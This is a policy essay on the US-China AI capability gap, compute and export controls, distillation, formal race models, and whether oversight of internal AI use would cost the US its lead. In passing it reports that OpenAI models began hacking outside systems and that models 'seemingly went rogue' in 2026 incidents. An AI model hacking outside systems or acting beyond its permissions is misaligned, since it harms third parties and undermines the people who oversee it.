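On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and early 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a more recent gap on the same index, but between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On September 1, 2026, the best open model was five points behind. Epoch's average gap of eight points equals about four months, so five points is roughly two and a half months. The open model was probably Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called K3 the best open-weight model and likely the most capable Chinese model.

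The testing firm Artificial Analysis provides a second measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Five days later, American models filled the top ten places on the firm's main index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was four points in January.

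Part of that widening comes from a change in the test. On September 1, under an older version of the index, the best open model was only three points behind the leader. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But American models have also improved faster, with the best American score rising seven points in little over a month of rapid releases while the best Chinese score rose one.

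Claims of parity need some caution because developers can train for published tests. Moonshot said in July that K3 was comparable to the best American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that K3 came out only 37 days after Claude Fable 5, but warns against taking the benchmark results at face value. McGuire answered Moonshot's claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. The gap also differs by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Dan Wang's November essay for the Hoover Institution, *America and China*, puts the overall American lead at six to nine months. Six months is a reasonable working figure, though three would be defensible.

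### What public scores miss

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so China looked about two months behind. But a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos, had reportedly been in-house since February. Anthropic gave selected organizations access in April and did not release a model of the same class for general use until June. Measured from February, the gap would have been closer to six months.

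OpenAI canceled a release in September over safety concerns, so at least one American model may never appear in the public rankings. Chinese developers could be holding back strong models too. They seem to release quickly, but outsiders have no good way to check.

The gap between publicly released American and Chinese models is a poor guide to the effects of regulation. A rule that delayed releases would make China appear to catch up, even if American in-house research continued at full speed. Slowing internal use, on the other hand, could shrink the in-house lead while leaving the public gap unchanged for months. To know whether oversight was causing the country to lose its lead, a government would need to see the internal models, and light oversight is one way to get that information.

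### Forethought's case for an affordable slowdown

The most developed argument that the United States can afford to slow down comes from the research organization Forethought. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that slowing down is a good idea on safety grounds and asks what it would do to national security. By pacing, Parrack means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that developers spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. The main argument is as follows:

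1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This lead would take years to close, whereas the lead in research is only a few months.
2. As AI gets better at research, compute turns into research speed, because it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.
3. One leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks, so this makes it only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models.
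4. The American developer can therefore spend some of its lead on safety and security and still keep up.

In step 3, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute would about double the speed. An American developer could therefore match its Chinese rival's speed using 29% of its own compute. Alternatively, it could spend twice as much compute on research as the rival, work about 1.4 times as fast, and have 43% of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

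The ninefold figure is at the high end. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven, which is also Wang's figure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of a little over six. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have only about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but American chips are more powerful on average. China's share by location also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

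The 3.5-fold gap between individual developers matters more here, and that estimate may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap is presumably smaller for larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

Parrack also argues that the United States would be fine even if it lost its research lead, because it could still run nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and military. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. That figure assumes only one American research effort. If three American developers each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15, which hardly weakens the argument.

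Another argument is that pacing may not slow developers down at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. This is plausible, but pacing is meant to allow more time for safety research. A careful developer that reaches the next model as early as a reckless one has fewer accidents but gains no extra time for that research.

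A waiting period, unlike a cap on compute, would let a developer keep its full advantage in compute. If the developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, its previous model would probably still be at least as good as anything they have during a 90-day wait.

### How the compute advantage could fail

One of the three objections to this argument that Parrack lists is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. This is a real concern because the ninefold ratio compares whole countries, and each American developer works alone. Suppose the leading Chinese developer has a fifth of China's compute. An American rival with 3.5 times that developer's compute would have 70% as much as all of China. A Chinese project that pooled all of the country's compute would have 1.4 times as much as the American company and, on the square-root rule, would do research about 20% faster.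 If it pooled only half, the American company would still be ahead.

Pooling compute would also have drawbacks for Beijing. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are focused more on using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and public services, than on building artificial general intelligence (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). A national research project would take compute away from those uses. It would also have to combine different kinds of hardware, since domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. But the Chinese state probably has enough leverage over its companies to order such a project. American developers would find it harder to pool their compute, because antitrust law limits how closely they can cooperate.

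Another objection is that export controls might fail during an American slowdown. A wait of a few weeks would give Chinese chipmakers almost no help, but a slowdown of several years could give them time to catch up. According to Chan, Chinese chipmakers hope to increase advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Each of those chips is much weaker than Nvidia's. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it predicts will be the crucial period for an intelligence explosion.

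Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. American officials can't see unreleased Chinese models, so they might slow American developers for too long and realize it only when a better Chinese model appeared. If China got two months ahead, an American developer that still worked 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival would catch up in a little over two months. But the 1.9 applies only when both have equally good models, and the American developer's would now be worse. If each generation of models made research 1.5 times as fast (an invented figure), a developer one generation behind would still work about 1.3 times as fast as its rival because it has more compute. Two generations behind, it would work at about 85% of the rival's speed and fall further behind.

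Under these assumptions, a small loss would be recoverable, but a large one might not be. This is a good reason to write waits and caps so that the government can lift them quickly.

### What would the gap be after a slowdown?

Most participants in the debate subtract the delay from today's gap between American and Chinese developers, which assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed whatever the Americans did. A LessWrong post from December 1 by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argues that the size of the gap after a slowdown is what matters. They want American companies to pace themselves even without a deal with China, so they need to know whether China would catch up in the meantime.

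They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and the use of American models in Chinese research.

A simple model shows why the division matters. Let the American lead be g months of progress at full American speed. Let u be the current American speed, with full speed equal to 1, and let h be the speed Chinese developers could manage on their own. Copying adds more when there is more to copy, so Chinese speed is h + k × g, and each month the lead changes by

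u − h − k × g.

Suppose the American lead is six months and stays stable when American developers go at full speed. Then k = (1 − h) / 6. The table uses entirely invented inputs to show what happens when American developers slow down and Chinese developers do everything they can to catch up.

| Home-grown share of Chinese speed | Lead after a year at 80% speed | Lead after a year at half speed | When China draws level |
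|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 months | None | After 30 months at 80% speed, or 12 months at half speed |
| 60% | 4.3 months | 1.9 months | After about 24 months at half speed, but never at 80% |
| 0% | 5.0 months | 3.4 months | Never |

In this model, China overtakes the United States only if American developers slow below the speed Chinese developers could manage alone. Otherwise the lead shrinks and levels off, because Chinese developers have less and less to copy. With a home-grown share of 60% and American research at 80% speed, the lead would settle at three months.

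The Substack essay *America First* points out the same tension in the public debate. People who say that Chinese progress comes mostly from copying public American models often also fear that China would overtake a slower United States. If the first claim is right, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too. Conversely, Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

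The model is too optimistic about how much Chinese progress would slow if American research did. What China gains from distilling and using American models depends on how good those models are, but smuggled chips and returning researchers would help it as much as before. Chinese developers would also still have things to learn from what American companies already knew when the slowdown began. The share of Chinese progress that would slow is therefore smaller than the share that derives from the United States, and nobody has measured it well.

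### How much does distillation explain?

tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it has a large effect and is relatively easy to prevent. There is good evidence that it happens on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fudan University (2026) recounts in an analysis of the dispute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns.

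On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Fudan University argues that the American campaign is politically motivated and that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI aligned with its own interests.

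How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is much less clear. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan takes the second view. Distillation can improve a model only so much, and Chinese researchers have published innovations that American researchers take seriously.

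*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone who uses distillation at the AI company Zyphra, explains why training on another model's outputs may have only a modest effect. Developers mostly use these outputs as cheap starting material in the middle stages of training. The largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese developers could also pay domestic experts to write the starting material instead, but copying a model is far cheaper and easier.

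If this account is right, cutting off distillation would raise Chinese costs more than it would limit Chinese capability, and the home-grown share in the table would be fairly high. The recent widening of the gap is weak evidence against it. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and links this to a crackdown on distillation, export controls and problems with domestic chips. But the crackdown coincided with a burst of American releases and a new version of a major index, so its effect is hard to isolate.

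### How does oversight compare with chip exports?

American policy on chips could change the balance with China far more than light oversight would. Scott Alexander compares the two using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The third column below applies Forethought's square-root rule to the ratios between the two countries' additions. The last row starts from the ratio with smuggling and adds the higher of Alexander's estimates for the cost of oversight, 2% of the cost of training.

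| Scenario | American advantage in added compute | Implied advantage in research speed |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling and no permitted sales | 31-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| The United States permits sales of advanced chips | About 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Smuggling continues and oversight adds 2% to costs | 9.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Oversight would have to make American compute five times as expensive to do as much damage to the American lead as permitted chip sales to China. The Institute for Progress also considered a scenario in which aggressive chip exports gave China the advantage.

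These ratios describe chips added in a single year, so the total stock of chips would change more slowly. The research speeds are only illustrative because they treat each country as one developer. The scenario with permitted sales has not fully happened, since the US government has approved only limited exports and the Chinese government has discouraged purchases.

Chip smuggling continues, however. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The US agency responsible for stopping them spends about $50 million a year on chip enforcement, according to Alexander, which is less than 2% of the value of the chips smuggled through that one route.

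Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of AI safety rules, including Sacks, have also worked to loosen export controls on chips. Someone who objects to a 2% cost because it helps China should object far more strongly to selling China the chips. Supporters of exports reply that dependence on American chips discourages China from developing its own. Chan partly agrees, saying that although the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, they have also pushed Chinese developers to work with domestic chipmakers and may speed up the country's chip industry in the long run. Chan still wants to keep controls on the most advanced chips.

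Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls and action against distillation, warning that Chinese companies could otherwise catch up by 2028. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A government could still combine them with oversight of internal use, and effective export enforcement would probably add much more to the American lead than a quarterly risk summary or yearly audit would take away.

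### What if a few weeks are decisive?

The best case against slowing down is that the first developer to fully automate AI research might improve its models so quickly that no one else could catch up. If so, a lead of a few weeks could decide the outcome, regardless of the average gap. The winner's advantage in compute a year later would be irrelevant, and so would the fact that earlier leads never lasted.

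Some proposed rules are strict enough for this argument to apply. Lifland forecast that repeated waits of 60 to 90 days would cause a two-month delay. If China continued at its present speed, that delay would use up two-thirds of a 93-day lead, and an unexpected advance in Chinese research or a successful theft of model weights could eliminate the rest. A 14-day wait would use up much less of the lead, and light oversight almost none.

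The evidence for the premise is still weak. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that what OpenAI and Anthropic had published was not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, which makes acceleration more plausible but is still far from a runaway process in which the first developer to arrive can never be caught.

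Abiri takes nearly the opposite view, that leads fade too quickly to justify giving up oversight. For example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Abiri concedes that giving up oversight might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or breakthroughs in defense, but doubts that a lead would last long enough.

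A small lead cannot both fade and compound over the same period. If opponents of oversight cite China's history of catching up to show that the American lead is fragile, and recursive self-improvement to show that it is decisive, they have to explain when leads stop fading and start compounding.

The record so far fits neither view perfectly. Chinese developers have matched individual American models within months, as Abiri would expect, but American companies have kept releasing better ones, so the United States has stayed ahead since 2023. The growing gap in late 2026 could be an early sign that leads have begun to compound. It could also come from the new test, tighter restrictions on China or an unusually busy autumn for American developers. A few more months of data should help tell these explanations apart.

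## Could oversight strengthen the country that adopts it?

Some oversight could probably strengthen the country that adopts it, mainly by making it harder for rivals to steal a developer's models and methods. But nobody has measured this gain, and a waiting period would need far larger benefits than a reporting duty to be worthwhile. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow the United States relative to China or speed it up.

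### Protecting models and research secrets

A thief who copies a finished model gets the results of very expensive research without doing any of it. Alexander called SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books, because it makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights. How much theft this requirement prevents depends on whether companies improve their security once they have to describe it.

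*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of what better security could be worth. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also absorbs knowledge from the leader ("diffusion"). If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Cutting diffusion by 10% would add about 18 days, and halving it would raise the total to 14.9 months.

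Adding 2% to training costs, the higher of Alexander's estimates for light oversight, would set a developer back three to six days. Security rules would therefore offset that delay if they cut diffusion by only 2% or 3%. The comparison is loose, because Gan's inputs are illustrative and a follower also learns from published work, which security rules wouldn't affect.

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights even without a law, but they will probably spend less on security than their country would want. A company whose model is stolen loses some sales, while its country may lose much of its lead. Anthropic fixed thousands of security issues during its training delay, which shows that it was willing to improve its security but also that it had left much undone.

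Alexander adds that chips that report their location would help end smuggling. Chipmakers are unlikely to volunteer for this because, he thinks, they would rather avoid awkward questions about where their exports end up. But a government could require such chips without overseeing internal use of AI.

### Finding faults early

Checking an in-house agent's work earlier could save time overall. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarizes the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." For example, if an agent writes faulty training code and nobody notices for three months, the developer may have to repeat much of the work done in that time.

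The evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has shown that outside inspectors would have prevented OpenAI's failed runs and forced pauses. There is better evidence that companies sometimes need outside pressure. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report summarized by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

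On September 29, 2026, the day that report appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, so it is weak evidence that companies would have done this without being asked.

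If the companies keep their promises, a law requiring the same things would add little burden and change little. It would help when a company was behind schedule and wanted to skip an audit it had promised.

### Avoiding an accident that brings harsher rules

Alexander argues that governments overreact after catastrophes, so modest rules now could prevent severe rules later. He thinks even a small AI accident could set off a reaction like the one aviation faced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In his view, adding 1% to training costs would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe.

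Whether oversight saves research time depends heavily on its type, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an accident would make the government halt research for 180 days, and oversight would halve the chance of one (both figures are invented). Oversight with a 1% cost would set a developer back two to three days, so it would save time on average if the chance of an accident without oversight were above about 3%. A waiting period that delayed research by 60 days a year would save time only if that chance were above 67% a year.

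Accidents in 2026 brought mostly mild political responses. The White House met AI companies in August to discuss reviewing frontier models before launch, after several incidents in which models seemingly went rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The proposed review was voluntary, as was the accord that followed. The closest to an overreaction was the June export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. California's safety law, by then in force for more than five months, did not prevent that order.

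Companies have some reason to avoid accidents even without regulation. But any harsh new rules after an accident would probably apply to every developer, so a company that prevents an accident gets only part of the benefit and has less reason to pay for prevention.

### Trust among customers and allies

At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Both men have products to sell, and their statements express hopes. Abiri claims more broadly that investment flows toward regulated markets, which resembles Porter's hypothesis that well-designed rules can make companies more competitive.

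The argument is weaker for internal use because customers and allies rarely see what they are being asked to trust. California's summaries of internal risk are confidential. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release. An allied government would get little reassurance from a test whose terms it can't read, and more from a published summary of an independent audit.

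Developers would pursue this benefit without being required to, because the company that earns the trust also gets the sales. But they can't easily make their promises believable on their own. A law with penalties could help, provided outsiders can see whether companies comply.

### A signal to cautious officials abroad

China has its own debate about whether it can risk being cautious, and Alexander suggests that American safety rules might give Chinese officials who favor caution more room to argue for it. This is plausible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. The two governments agreed to their AI dialogue in September 2026, when Congress had passed no frontier AI law, so regulation was evidently not a precondition for talks.

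*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that one country's visible caution might encourage caution in another. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. But those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, so China, which is behind, may be less likely than the leading country to reciprocate. It is unknown how well a laboratory game predicts the behavior of governments.

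Secrecy weakens any signal a country sends, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Individual companies can't do much to send that signal either, because a pledge by Anthropic is little indication of what Washington will require of Anthropic's competitors.

### When does regulation help in a race?

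*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem in which developers race toward a large final prize and choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. The values below come from one of the paper's examples.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| B | Final prize | 10,000 |
| b | Revenue available in each round | 4 |
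| c | Cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| s | Speed of an unsafe developer (a safe one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| p_r | Probability that an always-unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything | Varies |
| p_fo | Probability per round that others discover unsafe work, which costs the developer that round's revenue | 0.5 |

Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers imitate whoever does best.

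In this example the prize is so large that revenue and safety costs barely matter. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, so each earns 5,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 a round. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds. Against a safe opponent, it wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster, which is worth 150 a round. Two unsafe developers share the prize, so each earns 75 a round if it avoids disaster. Multiplying the unsafe developers' payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster gives their average payoffs per round.

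| Risk of disaster (p_r) | Both safe, each | Both unsafe, each | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | 15 |

When the risk is 20%, both developers do better by ignoring safety, so a rule requiring precautions would reduce their payoffs. Regulation helps at 60%, where both would prefer a safe race but each can gain by cheating, and unsafe behavior spreads through imitation. At 90%, safe behavior spreads without regulation.

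A safe race is better for both developers when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. Safe behavior spreads by imitation when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% here. Regulation is useful when p_r is between these two values. With more than two developers, this range widens, and safe behavior no longer spreads without regulation at any value of p_r.

If the prize is very far away, revenue matters more and safe behavior usually prevails. Han and colleagues find that, in this case, regulators should encourage faster, riskier work at some low or intermediate levels of risk.

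The case against regulation at low risk relies on the model measuring welfare by the developers' average payoffs. Including harm to the general public would justify safety rules at a lower risk. The model also offers little support for the argument from trust. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which builds on the same model, treats being found out as customers refusing to use an unsafe developer's products. The developer loses revenue but can still win the final prize, so the threat of losing customers does little to deter it when the prize is close and very large.

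### What if the rule binds only one country?

The regulator in Han and colleagues' model can influence every developer, whereas a one-sided rule would reach only one country's. If two countries are racing unsafely at a 60% risk and one makes its developers act safely, that country's payoff falls from 30 to zero and its rival's rises from 30 to 60, leaving the total unchanged.

The rule can still benefit the first country if the rival might adopt it too. Each country would then get a payoff of 50, so the first country gains on average if the chance that the rival follows is above 60%. That threshold falls to 15% if the risk is 90%, but at a 20% risk the first country doesn't gain on average even if the rival is certain to follow.

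These results exaggerate the danger for a country that already has a lead. In the model, both sides start level, so a one-day advantage would win the whole prize. An American developer several months ahead would not lose first place if a risk summary delayed it by three days.

Leads do matter in an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Each team also has a level of "enmity" toward the others, which is how bad it considers a rival's success compared with a disaster.

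The main result is that more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If there are only two teams but they know each other's skill, the chance is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

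All teams in this model face the same rules, as do the two players in a later race model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But when Armstrong and colleagues let the teams see one another's skill, the further ahead the leader is, the more safety it can choose without losing the race. This result supports modest oversight by a country with a comfortable lead. It is also a reason to keep detailed reports on unreleased models confidential, even though secrecy weakens trust and signaling.

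### When only one side adds safety

Gan's model of two countries fits the question better, because the leader can restrain itself while the follower races. Gan assumes that one country developing AI alone at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the upper end of the range he considers. With both countries at full speed, the chance that either causes one is 80%. The leader's policy changes that figure considerably.

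| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Gives 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% |
| Has its researchers use models from some months earlier | 87% |
| Slows down whenever risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

Using older models closely resembles a waiting period, so the 87% figure counts against that proposal. Using older models makes the leader's own development safer but slows it mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with a powerful model and less safety knowledge. Safety research does much better because it makes the leader's later models safer too.

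The ranking depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the follower never slows, learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and can cause a global catastrophe by itself. It also assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes, perhaps because that country's AI can defend against the other's. Without this last assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause by both countries rises from 7% to 79%. The model is therefore better for showing how a one-sided wait could backfire than for estimating how likely that is.

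### Who gets the benefit?

Opponents can accept that oversight makes the world safer and still object that one country bears the burden of a benefit everyone shares. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone would risk losing its lead without making anyone safer, and that countries face the same problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, quantifies a milder version of this claim. It models a race among three companies in which a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three stand to gain. Each company therefore gives too little weight to the danger it creates. If one cuts its research almost to nothing, the others slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three would reduce it to 6%, so restraint by one company achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common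 rule would.

A national law applies to all the companies it covers, so it could slow a race among American developers that none of them can safely leave. But it does not bind the foreign rival, and in the two-country model, the limit that works best among domestic companies would let the trailing country overtake them after about 13.6 months.

The objection is weakest where the benefits of oversight stay in the country that adopts it. Better security protects that country's lead, and so does avoiding a domestic accident that would halt research. Trust also mainly helps the regulated developers. By contrast, a lower risk of global catastrophe benefits everyone, and a signal to Beijing is worth little unless Beijing responds.

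A country that adopts oversight alone can still benefit, even though its rivals share the added safety, because a catastrophe would harm it too. Gan's two-country paper gives an illustrative example in which a country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. If the country pauses while its rival races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 20%, but the country's payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.6 because it gives up control. If survival were worth more than 3 and everything else stayed the same, pausing alone would be the better choice. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these values, and the example concerns a complete pause. A country that only required audits and incident reports would give up much less control, so it could value survival less and still come out ahead.

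## Have AI companies moved development abroad, or only withheld products?

AI companies have repeatedly withheld products from the European Union, usually for a few months and usually because of privacy or competition law. Some have also moved development across borders, but in the best-documented cases they did so to get chips or foreign capital. In none of these cases did a frontier developer move its research to escape a safety rule. But hardly any government has tried a strict rule on internal use, so the lack of such cases is limited evidence that one wouldn't drive research abroad.

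### Two different responses

In a geofenced launch, a company releases a product in some countries and withholds it in others. It loses sales in the countries it leaves out, but its researchers and computers stay where they were. A company relocates development when it moves training, research or internal use to another jurisdiction.

Whether it makes sense for a company to withhold products or move development abroad depends on what triggers the rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover a foreign company that keeps both its systems and their output out of the EU, as Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) explain in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. Such a company can therefore avoid the Act entirely by withholding both from the EU market. Withholding products would not avoid a rule triggered by in-house work, because that rule can apply even when a developer offers no product.

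A company facing a product rule can comply, withhold the product and lose sales, or move its development abroad. Suppose it picks the cheapest option. If it withholds the product, we know that doing so costs less than complying or moving, but not whether moving would cost less than complying. The objection that regulation drives research abroad depends on that last comparison. Under a rule on internal use, withholding the product would not avoid the rule, so the company would have to choose between complying and moving.

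Withheld launches are therefore weak evidence for both opponents and supporters of regulating internal use. They don't show that developers would move abroad to avoid such a rule, since withholding a product was much easier than moving. They also don't show that developers would stay, since product rules gave them little reason to leave.

A developer might also relabel its work. Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They expect some companies to present commercial work as research to fit the AI Act's research exemption. They compare this with Japan's use of a similar exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A company using a model internally could call it a prototype under test, which would be far cheaper than moving a laboratory. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision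 of the AI Act as of 2025, when most of its duties had yet to take effect.

### What companies have withheld

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the place affected | Gap | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Throughout | Italy: blocked March 31, 2023, restored April 28 | 4 weeks | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | March 21, 2023 (US and UK) | EU: July 13, 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Privacy |
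| Meta's Threads | July 5, 2023 | EU: December 14, 2023 | 5 months | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 25, 2024 | EU: excluded by the license | No end date | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 (US) | EU: April 2025 | About 5 months | Competition |
| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | EU: no date given at launch | Open | Competition |

Privacy regulators caused the first two delays. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training on personal information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people to object to training on their data. Google extended Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said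 Google had not yet given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, with extra privacy controls.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The decision stemmed from a dispute over training on Europeans' public posts, which the Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law is almost the same, so it seems to have worried more about how regulators would apply the law than about its wording. The license for Llama 3.2 then barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the vision models directly, though they could use the text-only ones.

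Meta also had a research laboratory in Paris at the time, and much of the team behind the first Llama model had worked there. It withheld a product from Europe without moving that research elsewhere, so the two responses do not always go together.

Threads is a social network, not an AI product, but its launch followed the same pattern. Meta's executives cited uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services and requires them to open some functions to rivals. Apple cited the same law in June 2024, when it said "regulatory uncertainties" would keep Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, from EU users that year, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). The features reached EU iPhones in April 2025, about five months after American ones, according to The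 Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026).

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) doubted Apple's explanation at the time. It found the link between the delay and Apple's stated concerns unclear, and asked whether Apple had strategic reasons. Apple has used such delays to argue against the law. In September 2025 it said the DMA was giving European consumers fewer choices, because they had to wait for new features or went without them (Apple, 2025).

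The dispute resumed in 2026 over Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can act across a user's apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced in June that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get the assistant when the new operating systems came out. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps. It had proposed phasing in, over 18 months, an intermediary program that would let rivals use the same functions safely.

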